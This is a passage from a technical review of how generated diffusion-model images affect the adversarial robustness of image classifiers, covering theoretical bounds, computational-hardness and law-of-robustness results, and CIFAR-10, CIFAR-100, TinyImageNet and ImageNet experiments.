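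For a classifier with unlimited capacity, it can be enough that the generator covers all the kinds of real images, even if it produces them at different frequencies. Such a classifier can fit every generated image, and everything within the perturbation limit of it, without errors. It then makes no errors on any region of real images, because the generator sometimes produces images from that region too. Frequency matters for a network with limited capacity, because it can't fit every image and mostly fits the most common ones. If 99% of its training images are blurs, most of its capacity goes to fitting blurs.

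Proposition 2 needs a slightly stronger assumption than it states. Its conditions only require realistic images with different labels to be farther apart than the perturbation limit, but they need to be at least twice the limit apart. If two such images are closer than that, an attack can turn both into the same image halfway between them. A classifier can give that image only one label, so it must get one of the two wrong.

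None of the four conditions holds exactly in practice, but violations differ in what they cost:

Gowal and colleagues labelled their generated images with a classifier that is right on 95.68% of CIFAR-10 test images. Adding a million diffusion-model images labelled this way raised the robust accuracy of WRN-28-10 from 54.44% to 60.73%. When they used a classifier that is right on only 74.47% of test images, robust accuracy still reached 58.15%, so the poorer labels removed less than half of the gain.

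Sehwag and colleagues trained a small network, ResNet-18, to tell generated images from real ones. It was right 98.3% of the time on images from DDPM, the diffusion model that Gowal and colleagues used. Guessing would give 50%, so the two distributions are clearly different. They may still be close in the sense of Theorem 1, because a network can tell distributions apart by a tiny but consistent difference.

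Ordinary classifiers have almost no robust accuracy, so nearly every realistic image has a neighbour within the perturbation limit that they mislabel. Random sampling from a generative model rarely produces one of these neighbours. Gowal and colleagues note that even strong attacks need thousands of attempts to find one without access to the gradients.

No finite sample can prove that a generator covers the full range of real images. As a rough check, Gowal and colleagues took 10,000 images from the diffusion model and found the nearest CIFAR-10 test image to each. These neighbours made up 49.1% of the test set, compared with 52.3% for real training images. This suggests broad coverage, though the model could still miss rare kinds of image.

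Unlimited capacity is the least realistic assumption, and Gowal and colleagues tested how much it matters by using another generator, BigGAN, as the true data distribution. They trained classifiers on a mixture of BigGAN images and blurs, then tested them on new BigGAN images. When the mixture was 99% blurs and 1% BigGAN images from all ten classes, the training distribution covered the test distribution but did not match it, and WRN-70-16 scored 17.37 points higher than ResNet-18. When the training images came from the test distribution, the difference between networks shrank and even the small ones made few errors under attack. This supports both propositions, but it is weaker evidence about CIFAR-10 itself, since BigGAN's images are probably less varied than photographs and easier to classify robustly.

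### Why robust training gains more than ordinary training

The bounds above do not explain why generated images improve robust accuracy so much more than clean accuracy. Xing, Song and Cheng explained this for linear and logistic regression in *Why Do Artificially Generated Data Help Adversarial Robustness?* (2022). In their set-up, a learner fits an ordinary model to n₁ real labelled examples, uses it to label n₂ generated ones, and trains adversarially on both sets.

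If n₂ is unlimited and there is no attack, this procedure achieves nothing, because the final model ends up equal to the model that assigned its labels. Under attack, the best model also depends on how the inputs vary. In the example with normally distributed inputs, the best robust weight in a direction with variance s is the best ordinary weight multiplied by s/(s + δ), where δ grows with the strength of the attack. If δ is 1, a direction with variance 4 keeps 80% of its weight and a direction with variance 0.25 keeps 20%. The robust model relies less on directions in which the inputs hardly vary, because a small attack there can outweigh the natural differences. Unlabelled images can be used to estimate these variances, so they help robust training even when they contain no information about the labels.

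Xing and colleagues then split the remaining error into a label cost, which comes from wrong labels, and a generator cost, which comes from the generated inputs (there is also a term for the interaction of the two). If real and generated examples are equally noisy, with variance v, the generator cost is roughly

$$\Big(\frac{n_2}{n_1+n_2}\Big)^2 b^2 + \frac{v}{n_1+n_2}$$

where the bias b measures how far the generator's distribution pulls the model away from the best robust one. With 50,000 real images, the two parts change as follows:

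| Generated images | Share of b² in the cost | Variance left, relative to real images alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 50,000 | 25% | 50% |
| 1 million | 91% | 4.8% |
| 10 million | 99% | 0.5% |
| 50 million | 99.8% | 0.1% |

The first million generated images remove over 95% of the variance, and the next 49 million remove nearly all of the rest. By then the formula includes almost all of the bias. The table only illustrates the formula, because the theorem requires the bias to be very small when n₂ is large.

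Giving the generated images less weight limits the damage from bias. Xing and colleagues prove that with the best weight, more generated images always help, even from a poor generator. They tested this on a two-class version of CIFAR-10, airplanes against cars, with 1,000 labelled photographs. They added unlabelled photographs in place of generated images, half from the right classes and half from the wrong ones. With equal weights, robust accuracy fell from 78.5% with 200 added photographs to 76.1% with 2,000, then rose to 86.2% with 18,000. With the best fixed weight, it rose from 78.7% to 79.6% and then to 87.5%.

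Their main theorem assumes that the generator did not learn from the n₁ real examples, which is false for the CIFAR-10 generators. They drop this assumption in one example, where two numbers in an input are less correlated the farther apart they are in the list. A generator that uses this fact estimates the correlations much better than one that measures each separately. With enough dimensions, the error from the generator becomes negligible compared with the error from the labels. Plain adversarial training on the same data has no obvious way to use the fact. The generator here adds an assumption but no data, and the classifier gains because the assumption is true.

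### What a perfect generator could not fix

*Adversarial Training with Generated Data in High-Dimensional Regression* (Xing, 2023) studied the most favourable case for a generator, an unlimited supply of inputs from exactly the right distribution. Real labelled examples were few relative to the number of dimensions. When the inputs vary equally in all directions, the final robust model is the original labelling model multiplied by a number below 1, so its direction doesn't change. More generated inputs therefore add no information about the labels beyond what the real examples provided.

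Carmon and colleagues' classifier approached the ideal direction even though a third of its labels could be wrong. The inputs in their Gaussian model form two clusters, and the positions of the clusters reveal the correct classifier. The inputs in Xing's regression model have no such structure, which explains why the two results differ. Photographs of frogs and trucks probably do form something like clusters, so a good generator may correct some of the labelling classifier's errors.

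The most accurate labelling model is also not always the best one to use. In simulations with 50 labelled examples and 200 dimensions, Xing varied a penalty on large weights in the labelling model. A penalty near zero was best for ordinary accuracy, but the best penalty for robustness was about 1 at attack strength 0.3 and 3 at strength 0.5. In *Adversarial Training in High-Dimensional Regression* (2025), Xing extended the theory to two-layer networks and found that they predict about as well as a linear model with a suitable penalty of this kind.

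The real distribution is not always the best one to generate from. *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through the Contrastive-Guided Diffusion Process* (Ouyang, Xie and Cheng, 2023) returns to the two-class Gaussian model, but with a generator that places the class averages c times as far apart as they really are. Guaranteeing a robust error of at most 0.1% then takes 1/c times as many generated examples as Carmon and colleagues needed. In simulations with 100 examples, robust accuracy was 83.4% with c = 1.5 and 82.4% with real examples. With ten examples the advantage was larger, 76.0% against 68.4%. A difference between generated and real images can therefore improve robustness. This is compatible with Theorem 1, which limits the size of the change in robustness but not its direction. But the generator has to move the averages apart along the right line, and a generator fitted to 50,000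 photographs has to estimate that line from them.

### What a count of generated images measures

Generating more images brings the training set closer to the generator's distribution, but not necessarily to the distribution of real photographs. Fifty million images from a fixed generator are independent draws from it, but they all share its errors. If the generator never produces a frog seen from below, none of the 50 million images shows one. Such omissions would be rare in 50 million independent photographs.

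The formula of Xing and colleagues gives a way to convert one count into the other. Leaving label errors aside, N generated images on their own have a cost of b² + v/N, while M real images have a cost of v/M. The two are equal when

$$M = \frac{1}{b^2/v + 1/N}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that b²/v were 1/500,000. One million generated images would then be worth about 333,000 real ones, 10 million would be worth about 476,000, and 50 million would be worth about 495,000. No number of generated images would be worth more than 500,000 real ones, though a better generator would raise that limit.

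Returns can diminish whether or not such a maximum exists. With a perfect generator, b is zero and the shortfall in robust accuracy is v/N, so each further million images would still help less than the one before. Accuracy would then approach the best that the network and its training can reach, whereas with a biased generator it usually levels off below that.

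## What theory says about model size and computation as limits

Even with a perfect generator, the best robust accuracy that a network and its training method can reach may be low. In some theoretical tasks, a modest number of samples is enough to determine a robust classifier, but no fast algorithm can find it. In others, the network is too small to represent a robust classifier.

### Enough samples but no fast way to learn

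*Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) lists four possible reasons why known classifiers are vulnerable to attack: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or researchers have not yet found the right algorithm. The paper gives evidence against the data explanation and for the computation explanation.

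The evidence against a shortage of data is a general bound on the number of examples a learner needs. If a robust classifier exists and belongs to a known list of N candidates, the learner can attack every candidate on the training examples and keep the one with the fewest errors. A poor candidate is unlikely to do well on many examples by luck, so the number of examples needed grows only with log N. Even a list of 2^d candidates takes only on the order of d examples, though the search may take exponentially long. Bubeck and colleagues extended the bound to data that a neural generator can approximate, where the number of examples needed grows roughly with the generator's number of weights times its number of layers. For a generator with ten million weights, that guarantee requires far more than the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, so it does not show that CIFAR-10 is large enough.

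For the third reason, they constructed a task in which each input is a list of d numbers and the two classes differ only along a few hidden directions. Along all other directions, both classes are Gaussian noise. Along each hidden direction, the values of each class cluster around a set of points, and the two sets interleave like the teeth of two combs. The points are placed so that the mean, the variance and many higher moments match those of the noise, so the inputs look like noise to someone who doesn't know the hidden directions. Knowing those directions makes it possible to identify the class even after a sizeable change to the input.

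One additional number makes the task easy when there is no attack. It is 0 for one class and a small positive value for the other, so a linear classifier can use it to tell the classes apart, but an attacker can erase the difference.

This task can be learned from few samples, but not efficiently, meaning in a running time that grows no faster than a fixed power of d. About d examples are enough to find the right directions by trying every candidate, but there are exponentially many candidates.

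Bubeck and colleagues proved that no such shortcut exists in the statistical-query model, which covers algorithms that learn from averages. In each query, the learner chooses a function with values between 0 and 1 and receives its average over each class, correct to within a tolerance τ, but never sees individual examples. Roughly T/τ² examples are enough to answer T queries, so more training data allows a smaller τ. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, fits this model because a gradient is an average over examples.

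A single query can distinguish the data from pure noise for only a tiny fraction of the possible hidden directions, so a learner needs exponentially many queries, even if τ is exponentially small. If CIFAR-10 were like this, training a fixed network on more generated images would leave its robust accuracy near chance however good the generator was, and ten times as much training would not help either. The proof requires no unproved assumptions, but it doesn't cover algorithms that use individual examples, such as nearest-neighbour classifiers.

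### Hardness from cryptography

Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, removed the restriction to statistical queries by relying on a standard cryptographic assumption. In their task, one class contains random bit strings, and the other contains strings that only the holder of a secret key can tell from random ones. Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, pointed out that the key allows fast classification only when the attacker changes a small, constant number of bits. They fixed this with error-correcting codes and weakened the assumption to the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert.

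Another of their constructions is directly relevant to generated images, because the learner can produce perfect new labelled examples and still cannot become robust. It uses a random linear code, a set of bit strings in which the sum of any two members is also a member. One class contains the strings in the code, and the other contains the same strings with every bit flipped.

1. From a moderate number of examples, the learner can work out the whole code and produce new members by adding old ones.
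2. Simple linear algebra then classifies any unaltered string.
3. An attacker flips a small random set of bits, on the order of √m in a string of length m, and the linear algebra fails.
4. Recovering the class is now as hard as "learning parity with noise", a problem that cryptographers believe no fast algorithm can solve.

A fast robust classifier exists. It uses a secret set of checks, each involving so few bits that it usually includes none of the flipped ones. Whoever chooses the code can build these checks in, but nobody knows a fast way to find them from the code alone. The learner has all the data it needs but too little computation to find the checks. More generated examples would add nothing, since each is a sum of examples the learner already has.

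All of these tasks are highly artificial, with secrets planted in the data and class markers that an attacker can erase. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn called whether robust learning is also hard on natural data the most important open question. Degwekar and colleagues gave a reason to doubt that it is. They proved that any task in which a fast robust classifier exists but no fast algorithm can learn one would yield a one-way function and, under some further conditions, a weak form of public-key encryption. They would find it very surprising if ordinary image classification produced either. However, their strict definition of hardness requires a single fast attack to defeat every fast learner, so the result doesn't rule out milder difficulties.

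Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is also evidence against the extreme form. No fast learner does noticeably better than chance under attack in these papers' tasks, but the RobustBench leader reaches 73.71% on CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%. This kind of hardness could explain at most some of the remaining errors, and none of the papers shows that it does.

### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a limit on robustness that depends on the network's size. They measured robustness by the Lipschitz constant Lip(f), the largest change in the output of f per unit of change in the input. A function with a small Lipschitz constant can't change its output much under a small attack.

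Take n training examples with d numbers each, labels that contain random noise of variance σ², and a network with p parameters. With high probability, every such network whose mean squared training error is at least η below σ² satisfies

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \;\gtrsim\; \frac{\eta}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

where the sign ≳ hides a constant and logarithmic factors. Fitting n labels generally takes about n parameters. Fitting them smoothly, with a Lipschitz constant of about 1, takes about nd.

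The argument is simplest for labels that are +1 or −1 at random:

1. Fix one function with Lipschitz constant L. On many kinds of high-dimensional data, smooth functions stay close to their average almost everywhere, a property called isoperimetry. The function can therefore be near +1 on a fair share of inputs or near −1 on a fair share, but not both. The rarer value has a probability of at most about e^(−d/L²).
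2. To fit n random labels, the function must take the rarer value on about half of the examples. The probability of this is about e^(−nd/L²), ignoring constants in the exponent.
3. A network with p parameters of limited size can represent about e^p noticeably different functions, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. The probability that any of them fits is at most about e^(p − nd/L²).
4. This probability is negligible unless p is at least about nd/L².

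About nd parameters are also enough, because a function can store every training image and its label in n(d + 1) numbers and place a smooth bump on each image.

The table shows nd for CIFAR-10's 3,072 colour values and for a much lower dimension of 40:

| Training images | nd with d = 3,072 | nd with d = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 154 million | 2 million |
| 1 million | 3.1 billion | 40 million |
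| 10 million | 31 billion | 400 million |
| 50 million | 154 billion | 2 billion |

With d = 3,072, the 267 million parameters of WRN-70-16 are enough for about 87,000 images. For 50 million images, the network would need 575 times as many parameters. At its actual size, the lower bound on its Lipschitz constant for that many images is about 24 times what it would be with nd parameters.

The true dimension is probably much lower than 3,072, because photographs fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values. The figure of 40 is a published estimate for the photographs in ImageNet. Bubeck and Sellke cite it along with a figure slightly above 10 for MNIST. If 40 were right for CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16 would have enough parameters for about 6.7 million images. But data confined to a small region can behave as if they had more dimensions, so these estimates may be too low for this purpose.

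Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with the MNIST experiments of Mądry and colleagues, and called the comparison highly speculative. In those experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. With 60,000 images and an effective dimension between 15 and 150, their product nd is between about 1 and 10 million. This is closer to the experimental results than the old rule of one parameter per example, but the assumed range of dimensions is wide enough to make agreement fairly easy.

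The law also applies only to networks whose training error is below the noise level. Bubeck and Sellke note that early stopping can avoid the law by ending training before the network fits the noise. A network of fixed size trained on millions of generated images may also stop fitting the noise, in which case the law doesn't limit how smooth the network can be.

Generated images may not have label noise in the required sense. Gowal and colleagues labelled theirs with an ordinary classifier, which always gives the same image the same label. The label therefore has no variance given the image, even where it is wrong. A class-conditional generator could produce nearly the same image under two labels, which would count as noise.

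For a fixed network that keeps fitting noisy labels as images are added, the law predicts that the minimum Lipschitz constant grows like √n, where n is the number of training images. The law concerns training error and worst-case smoothness, and it measures changes to the image by Euclidean distance instead of the l-infinity norm, so it does not directly predict a plateau in robust accuracy.

### Extensions of the law

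An ordinary Lipschitz constant is a poor measure of a classifier's robustness, because multiplying the classifier's scores by 100 raises the constant without changing any decision. Von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, replaced it with the average distance from an input to the decision boundary, which is close to the measure Sehwag and colleagues used. They found the same trade-off: combining a near-perfect fit with a large average distance takes on the order of nd parameters. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, this distance grew with the width of the network and then levelled off. They trained these networks without attacks, and the fully connected ones classified only about half of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The experiments support the benefit of size but do not test the nd estimate.

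Two of the law's conditions limit its scope. One is a bound on the size of the weights. Bubeck and Sellke constructed a three-layer network for which the law fails when the weights can be enormous. Shmalo (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights*, proved that the law holds, up to a logarithmic factor, for two-layer networks with the common ReLU activation, however large their weights.

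The other condition is isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) extends the law to data without it, but the general lower bound then grows only like n^(1/d). This is 1.006 for 50 million images and d = 3,072, so the bound hardly grows. The large parameter counts in the table therefore depend on photographs having something like isoperimetry. Von Berg and colleagues do not settle whether real data have this property, or whether the law fails when the effective dimension is small.

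Bubeck and Sellke also left open how their law relates to robust test error. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, proved one connection. If a function with Lipschitz constant L fits noisy labels η below the noise level, and an attack can move an input by ρ, the difference between its robust test loss and its robust training loss is at least

$$\eta - 2L\rho\sqrt{\sigma^2-\eta} - L^2\rho^2$$

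A smooth function that has memorized the noise also resists attacks on its training examples, but it cannot predict the noise in new labels. A robust generalization gap of about η is therefore unavoidable when Lρ is small. A larger network can make the memorized fit smoother, but this does not remove the gap.

More data can even reduce the robustness of a model that fits its training data exactly. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, studied methods that predict a number and pass exactly through every noisy training value. Such methods can learn as fast as any other when there is no attack, but not under attack, whatever their size, because an attacker can move a test input onto the nearby training point with the largest error. Additional examples put more of these points within reach, which Peng and Yang call the curse of sample size.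 By this argument, more generated images would harm a network that fits every noisy label exactly. The effect is probably small at the usual attack limit for CIFAR-10, since two separate images rarely agree to within 8/255 in all 3,072 values.

### A network too small for the robust classifier

Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, found that model size can limit robust accuracy even without noisy labels. They assume that any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart, and that an attack moves an input by less than r. A perfectly robust classifier then exists, and they ask how large a ReLU network must be to represent it.

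Resisting attacks on a finite training set takes comparatively few parameters. If the attack is also smaller than r/2, about Nd parameters are enough for N images, ignoring logarithmic factors, and some training sets require at least about √(Nd). For 50 million CIFAR-sized images, these figures are about 154 billion and 390,000. WRN-70-16's parameter count lies between them, so the theorems do not determine whether it could resist every such attack on a training set of that size.

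Resisting attacks on new images can require a much larger network. Li and colleagues place points on a regular grid in d − 1 dimensions and give each one an arbitrary label. They then shift each point slightly up or down in the last dimension, according to its label. Without an attack, a flat plane separates the classes. An attacker can undo the shift, so a robust classifier must recognize each point by its place on the grid and store a number of unrelated labels that is exponential in d. For such data, any network of less than exponential size has a robust test error above a fixed constant, provided that the distribution gives enough weight to every part of the data.

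Ordinary training would produce the flat plane here. *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) proposes this as a general reason why ordinary networks lack robustness: they fit simple features first and fail to learn more complex robust ones. Adversarial training makes the simple feature useless, but it can't increase the network's capacity to fit the complex ones.

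If a fixed network is too small in this sense, more generated images eventually stop helping, and the robust generalization gap closes while robust accuracy stays low. The grid example does not cleanly separate this limit from a shortage of samples, because its labels are arbitrary and a learner would also need exponentially many examples to learn them.

With r = 8/255 and d = 3,072, the formula for the minimum network size gives about 10^615 parameters, ignoring an unknown constant. This is a worst case over all separated datasets, and photographs are unlikely to resemble a grid of arbitrary labels. If the data lie on a smooth surface with only k dimensions, the required size is exponential in k instead of d. Li and colleagues proved that it can still be at least on the order of

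$$\Big(2r\sqrt{d/k}\Big)^{-k/2}$$

With the same r and d, and again ignoring the constant, this is about 160,000 parameters when k = 40 and about 10^23 when k = 100. WRN-70-16 has far more than 160,000 parameters, but no existing network has close to 10^23.

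## Experiments with and without generated images

The most informative CIFAR-10 experiments train the same network for the same number of steps, once with extra generated images and once without. It is harder to tell from record results how much the images helped, because most new records also came with a different generator, a different network or longer training.

### Extra photographs

In the first experiments, in 2019, two groups added real, unlabelled photographs to the CIFAR-10 training set and each trained a WRN-28-10 network. On RobustBench, the network of Carmon and colleagues has 59.53% robust accuracy, and the network from *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, by Alayrac and colleagues, has 56.03%. These networks share an architecture but differ by 3.5 points, so extra photographs alone do not determine robust accuracy. The TRADES network of Zhang and colleagues,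 also from 2019, has 53.08% without extra photographs, though it is slightly deeper and uses a perturbation limit of 7.9/255.

In 2020 Gowal and colleagues reached 62.76% with the same architecture and extra photographs, 3.2 points more than Carmon and colleagues. Much of that improvement probably came from better training settings, such as averaging the network's weights over many training steps. The reference figures come from their larger network, WRN-70-16, which reached 57.14% without the extra photographs and 65.87% with them.

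In 2021, *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi et al.) raised robust accuracy with extra photographs to 66.56%, again with WRN-70-16. This is still the best leaderboard result for a network trained on extra photographs but no generated images. By then, the creators of 80 Million Tiny Images had withdrawn the collection because it contained offensive images, which gave researchers another reason to look for a substitute.

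### The same network with and without generated images

In their 2021 paper, Gowal and colleagues added 100 million DDPM images to the training data of three networks. Robust accuracy rose from 50.64% to 58.50% for ResNet-18, from 54.44% to 63.38% for WRN-28-10, and from 57.14% to 66.10% for WRN-70-16. The two larger networks gained about 9 points each and the smallest gained 7.9. However, the networks given the 100 million images also trained for longer. With one million images and a shorter run, WRN-28-10 gained 6.3 points and WRN-70-16 gained 6.4.

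Wang and colleagues controlled the length of training more strictly. They defined an epoch as 50,000 images, whatever the size of the training set. With one million generated images, each epoch used 15,000 original and 35,000 generated images, so a network took the same number of training steps with or without generated images. After 400 epochs, WRN-28-10 had 54.37% robust accuracy without generated images and 63.35% with one million from EDM, a gain of about 9 points. Five repetitions of the run with generated images varied by about 0.12 points.

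Both of these figures use early stopping. Without it, the comparison would be between 45.29% and 63.50%, an apparent gain of 18 points, but about half of that would come only from correcting robust overfitting.

The value of generated images also depends on the length of training. Wang and colleagues trained WRN-28-10 for 400 and 800 epochs, with larger batches than before, and again used early stopping:

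| Epochs | No generated images | 20 million generated images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 54.57% | 63.69% | 9.12 |
| 800 | 53.13% | 65.66% | 12.53 |

Longer training slightly lowered robust accuracy without generated images but raised it with them. With 20 million images, it kept rising, reaching 67.31% after 2,400 epochs. A developer with only 50,000 images cannot benefit from more computation like this, so generated images help partly by making longer training worthwhile.

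Vision transformers, which cut an image into small patches and learn how the patches relate, may benefit even more. They have fewer built-in assumptions about images than convolutional networks and usually need more data. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues trained a transformer called ViT-B/2 for 1,000 epochs on different mixtures of original and generated images. Its accuracy against a 40-step PGD attack was 56.85% when trained only on CIFAR-10 and 73.77% when 90% of its training images were generated. They did not use early stopping, so some of this 17-point gain may again come from reduced overfitting. The result is also consistent with the idea that a generator with convolutional layers can pass on assumptions about images that the classifier lacks.

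### The best results on CIFAR-10

The table shows the best CIFAR-10 result without extra data in 2020 and the main improvements since then. All figures are for the usual limit of 8/255, and one epoch is again 50,000 images.

| Year | Generated images | Generator | Network | Epochs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Clean-robust gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | none | none | WRN-70-16 | 200 | 85.29% | 57.14% | 28.15 |
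| 2021 | 1 million | DDPM | WRN-70-16 | 800 | 88.54% | 64.20% | 24.34 |
| 2021 | 100 million | DDPM | WRN-70-16 | 2,000 | 88.74% | 66.10% | 22.64 |
| 2023 | 50 million | EDM | WRN-70-16 | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% | 22.56 |
| 2024 | 300 million | Discriminator Guidance | WRN-94-16 | 10,000 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 19.97 |
| 2025 | 50 million | EDM | ViT-L/2 | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.97% | 20.79 |

Rebuffi and colleagues set the first of these records with generated images, using one million from DDPM. Their network had the same architecture as the 2020 network but trained for four times as many epochs. They also used CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another.

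Sehwag and colleagues used ten million DDPM images but did not set a record. Their best network, a ResNeSt-152, has 62.79% robust accuracy on the leaderboard. Their WRN-34-10 has 60.27%, slightly less than the 60.73% that Rebuffi and colleagues reached with one million images and the similar WRN-28-10. Sehwag and colleagues trained the WRN-34-10 for only 200 epochs, so the comparison does not show that the extra nine million images were useless.

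Gowal and colleagues then had 100 million generated images, a hundred times as many as Rebuffi and colleagues, and trained for two and a half times as long, but gained only 1.9 points of robust accuracy. The network cannot have been trained on all of the generated images, because its 2,000 epochs covered 100 million images in total, including repeated originals.

The improvement from 2021 to 2023 is the easiest to interpret because the network and the number of epochs stayed the same while the number of generated images fell by half. Robust accuracy still rose by 4.6 points. Wang and colleagues used almost the same training procedure as Rebuffi and colleagues but replaced DDPM with EDM, so most of the improvement probably came from the generator and its labels.

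*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) used six times as many images as Wang and colleagues, a newer generator, a larger network and five times as many epochs. Together these changes raised robust accuracy by 3.0 points.

Bartoldson and colleagues also trained a smaller network, WRN-82-8, with about the same total computation as Wang and colleagues had used. It has 79 million parameters, less than a third as many as WRN-70-16, and reached 71.59%, 0.9 points above the previous record. A better generator and a better balance between network size and training length therefore account for 0.9 points of the 3.0-point gain. The other 2.1 points took much more computation. Another network, trained on generated images alone, reached 71.7%. Beating the 2023 record therefore doesn't require training directly on the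 original photographs, although the generator still had to learn from them.

Wu and colleagues went further without any new images. They reused the 50 million that Wang and colleagues had published and changed the classifier in three steps:

1. Replacing WRN-70-16 with ViT-B/2, which has 85 million parameters, raised robust accuracy from 70.69% to 71.31% after 2,000 epochs.
2. A larger transformer, ViT-L/2 with 302 million parameters, reached 72.17% after the same number of epochs.
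3. Training ViT-L/2 for 10,000 epochs brought it to 74.97%.

Longer training accounted for 2.8 of the 4.3 points. The first step also changed the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates) to one that ViT-B/2 needs to train well. The optimizer alone probably explains little, since Wu and colleagues found that it raised WRN-28-10's score by only 0.1 points.

The networks that set the last two records each trained on about 500 million examples, counting repeats. The 2024 network trained on each generated image about 1.5 times on average, and the 2025 network about eight times. The 2025 network scored higher with one sixth as many distinct images, which suggests that 50 million were enough for this length of training. The evidence is indirect, because the two networks have different architectures and nobody has trained the transformer on the larger set.

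With the network size fixed at WRN-28-10, robust accuracy rose from 54.44% without generated images to 63.38% with 100 million from DDPM and 67.31% with 20 million from EDM. *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (2024) changed the training loss and reached 67.73% with 20 million images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) also used the generator's internal features as a training signal and reached 67.86%, the best figure from 2026 but only about half a point above the 2023 result with EDM.

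### Which gaps have closed

On CIFAR-10, training with generated images now gives higher robust accuracy than training with extra photographs. The 2021 record was just above the reference figure but slightly below the 66.56% that Rebuffi and colleagues reached with photographs. The 2023 result exceeded both figures by more than 4 points. The comparison somewhat favours generated images, because the best result with photographs predates the long training runs of 2024 and 2025. A network trained on photographs with current methods might also score higher.

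The gap between clean and robust accuracy has narrowed by much less than robust accuracy has risen. Between 2020 and 2024, robust accuracy rose by 16.6 points and clean accuracy by 8.4, so the gap fell from 28.15 to 19.97 points. From 2021 to 2023, both accuracies rose by about 4.5 points, and the gap barely changed. The 2025 transformer has the highest robust accuracy, but its gap is 0.8 points wider than that of the 2024 network because clean accuracy rose even more than robust accuracy.

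Between 2020 and 2024, errors on unaltered images fell by 57%, from 14.71% to 6.32% of the test set. The additional errors under attack, which make up the clean-robust gap, fell by only 29%. More than three quarters of the remaining robust errors are on images that the classifier gets right until an attacker changes them.

Generated images also raise robust accuracy more than photographs do when the perturbation limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole change. At a limit of 128/255, WRN-70-16 has 74.50% robust accuracy without extra data, 82.32% with photographs and 84.86% with 50 million EDM images. The gap between clean and robust accuracy falls from 16.4 points without extra data to 10.7 points with the EDM images.

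### Other datasets

Generated images also help on other datasets, but by very different amounts. CIFAR-100 has as many training images as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes, so each class has 500 images. TinyImageNet has 200 classes and slightly larger images. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and about 1.3 million training photographs. The usual limit for ImageNet is 4/255 instead of 8/255.

| Dataset | Network | Generated images | Robust accuracy without | Robust accuracy with | Gain | Clean-robust gap, without and with |
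|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | WRN-70-16 | 50 million | 30.03% | 42.67% | 12.64 | 30.8, 32.6 |
| SVHN | WRN-28-10 | 50 million | 56.83% | 64.01% | 7.18 | 36.0, 31.6 |
| TinyImageNet | WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 21.56% | 23.40% | 1.84 | 30.0, 30.2 |
| TinyImageNet, generator trained on ImageNet | WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 21.56% | 31.30% | 9.74 | 30.0, 33.9 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 5 million | 44.44% | 45.30% | 0.86 | 24.3, 23.5 |
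| ImageNet, pretrained | ConvNeXt-B | 4 million | 49.40% | 54.34% | 4.94 | 22.5, 20.1 |
| ImageNet, pretrained | ViT-B/16 | 4 million | 51.62% | 54.88% | 3.26 | 22.1, 19.8 |

The first four results with generated images come from Wang and colleagues. On CIFAR-100 and SVHN, the networks that used generated images were trained for longer than those that didn't, so the gains in these rows are not due to the images alone.

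On CIFAR-100, extra photographs had raised robust accuracy by 6.9 points, to 36.88%. One million EDM images gave 38.69%, and 50 million gave nearly twice the gain from photographs. But the gap between clean and robust accuracy widened, because clean accuracy rose more. The best transformer of Wu and colleagues had an even wider gap of 38.4 points, with 82.45% clean accuracy and 44.07% robust accuracy. Generated images therefore do not always narrow the gap, even though it narrowed on CIFAR-10.

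On TinyImageNet, the gain from generated images depended heavily on the generator's training data. When Wang and colleagues trained EDM only on TinyImageNet's own training images, adding one million generated images raised robust accuracy by 1.8 points. When they used a version trained on the full ImageNet dataset, of which TinyImageNet is a subset, the same number raised it by 9.7 points. The second generator had learned from many photographs that are not in TinyImageNet, so it could supply new information about the classes. Using it is therefore more like adding real photographs than like using the CIFAR-10 generators. The two runs also mixed original and generated images in different proportions, but that is unlikely to explain a difference of nearly 8 points.

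In the first ImageNet experiment, Gowal and colleagues gained only 0.86 points in robust accuracy from generated images, and clean accuracy hardly changed. One possible reason is the size of ImageNet. Five million generated images are about four times its training set, whereas one million are 20 times the CIFAR-10 training set. ImageNet training may also be less limited by a shortage of images.

Huang and colleagues obtained larger gains in 2026 with a newer generator and stronger networks. They started with networks that had learned general visual features from a very large collection of unlabelled photographs, through a method called DINOv3. They then trained these networks against attacks for 100 epochs, with or without four million generated images, and repeated each experiment three times. With the generated images, ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network, gained 4.9 points, and the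 transformer ViT-B/16 gained 3.3. Results varied by less than half a point between runs, far less than either gain.

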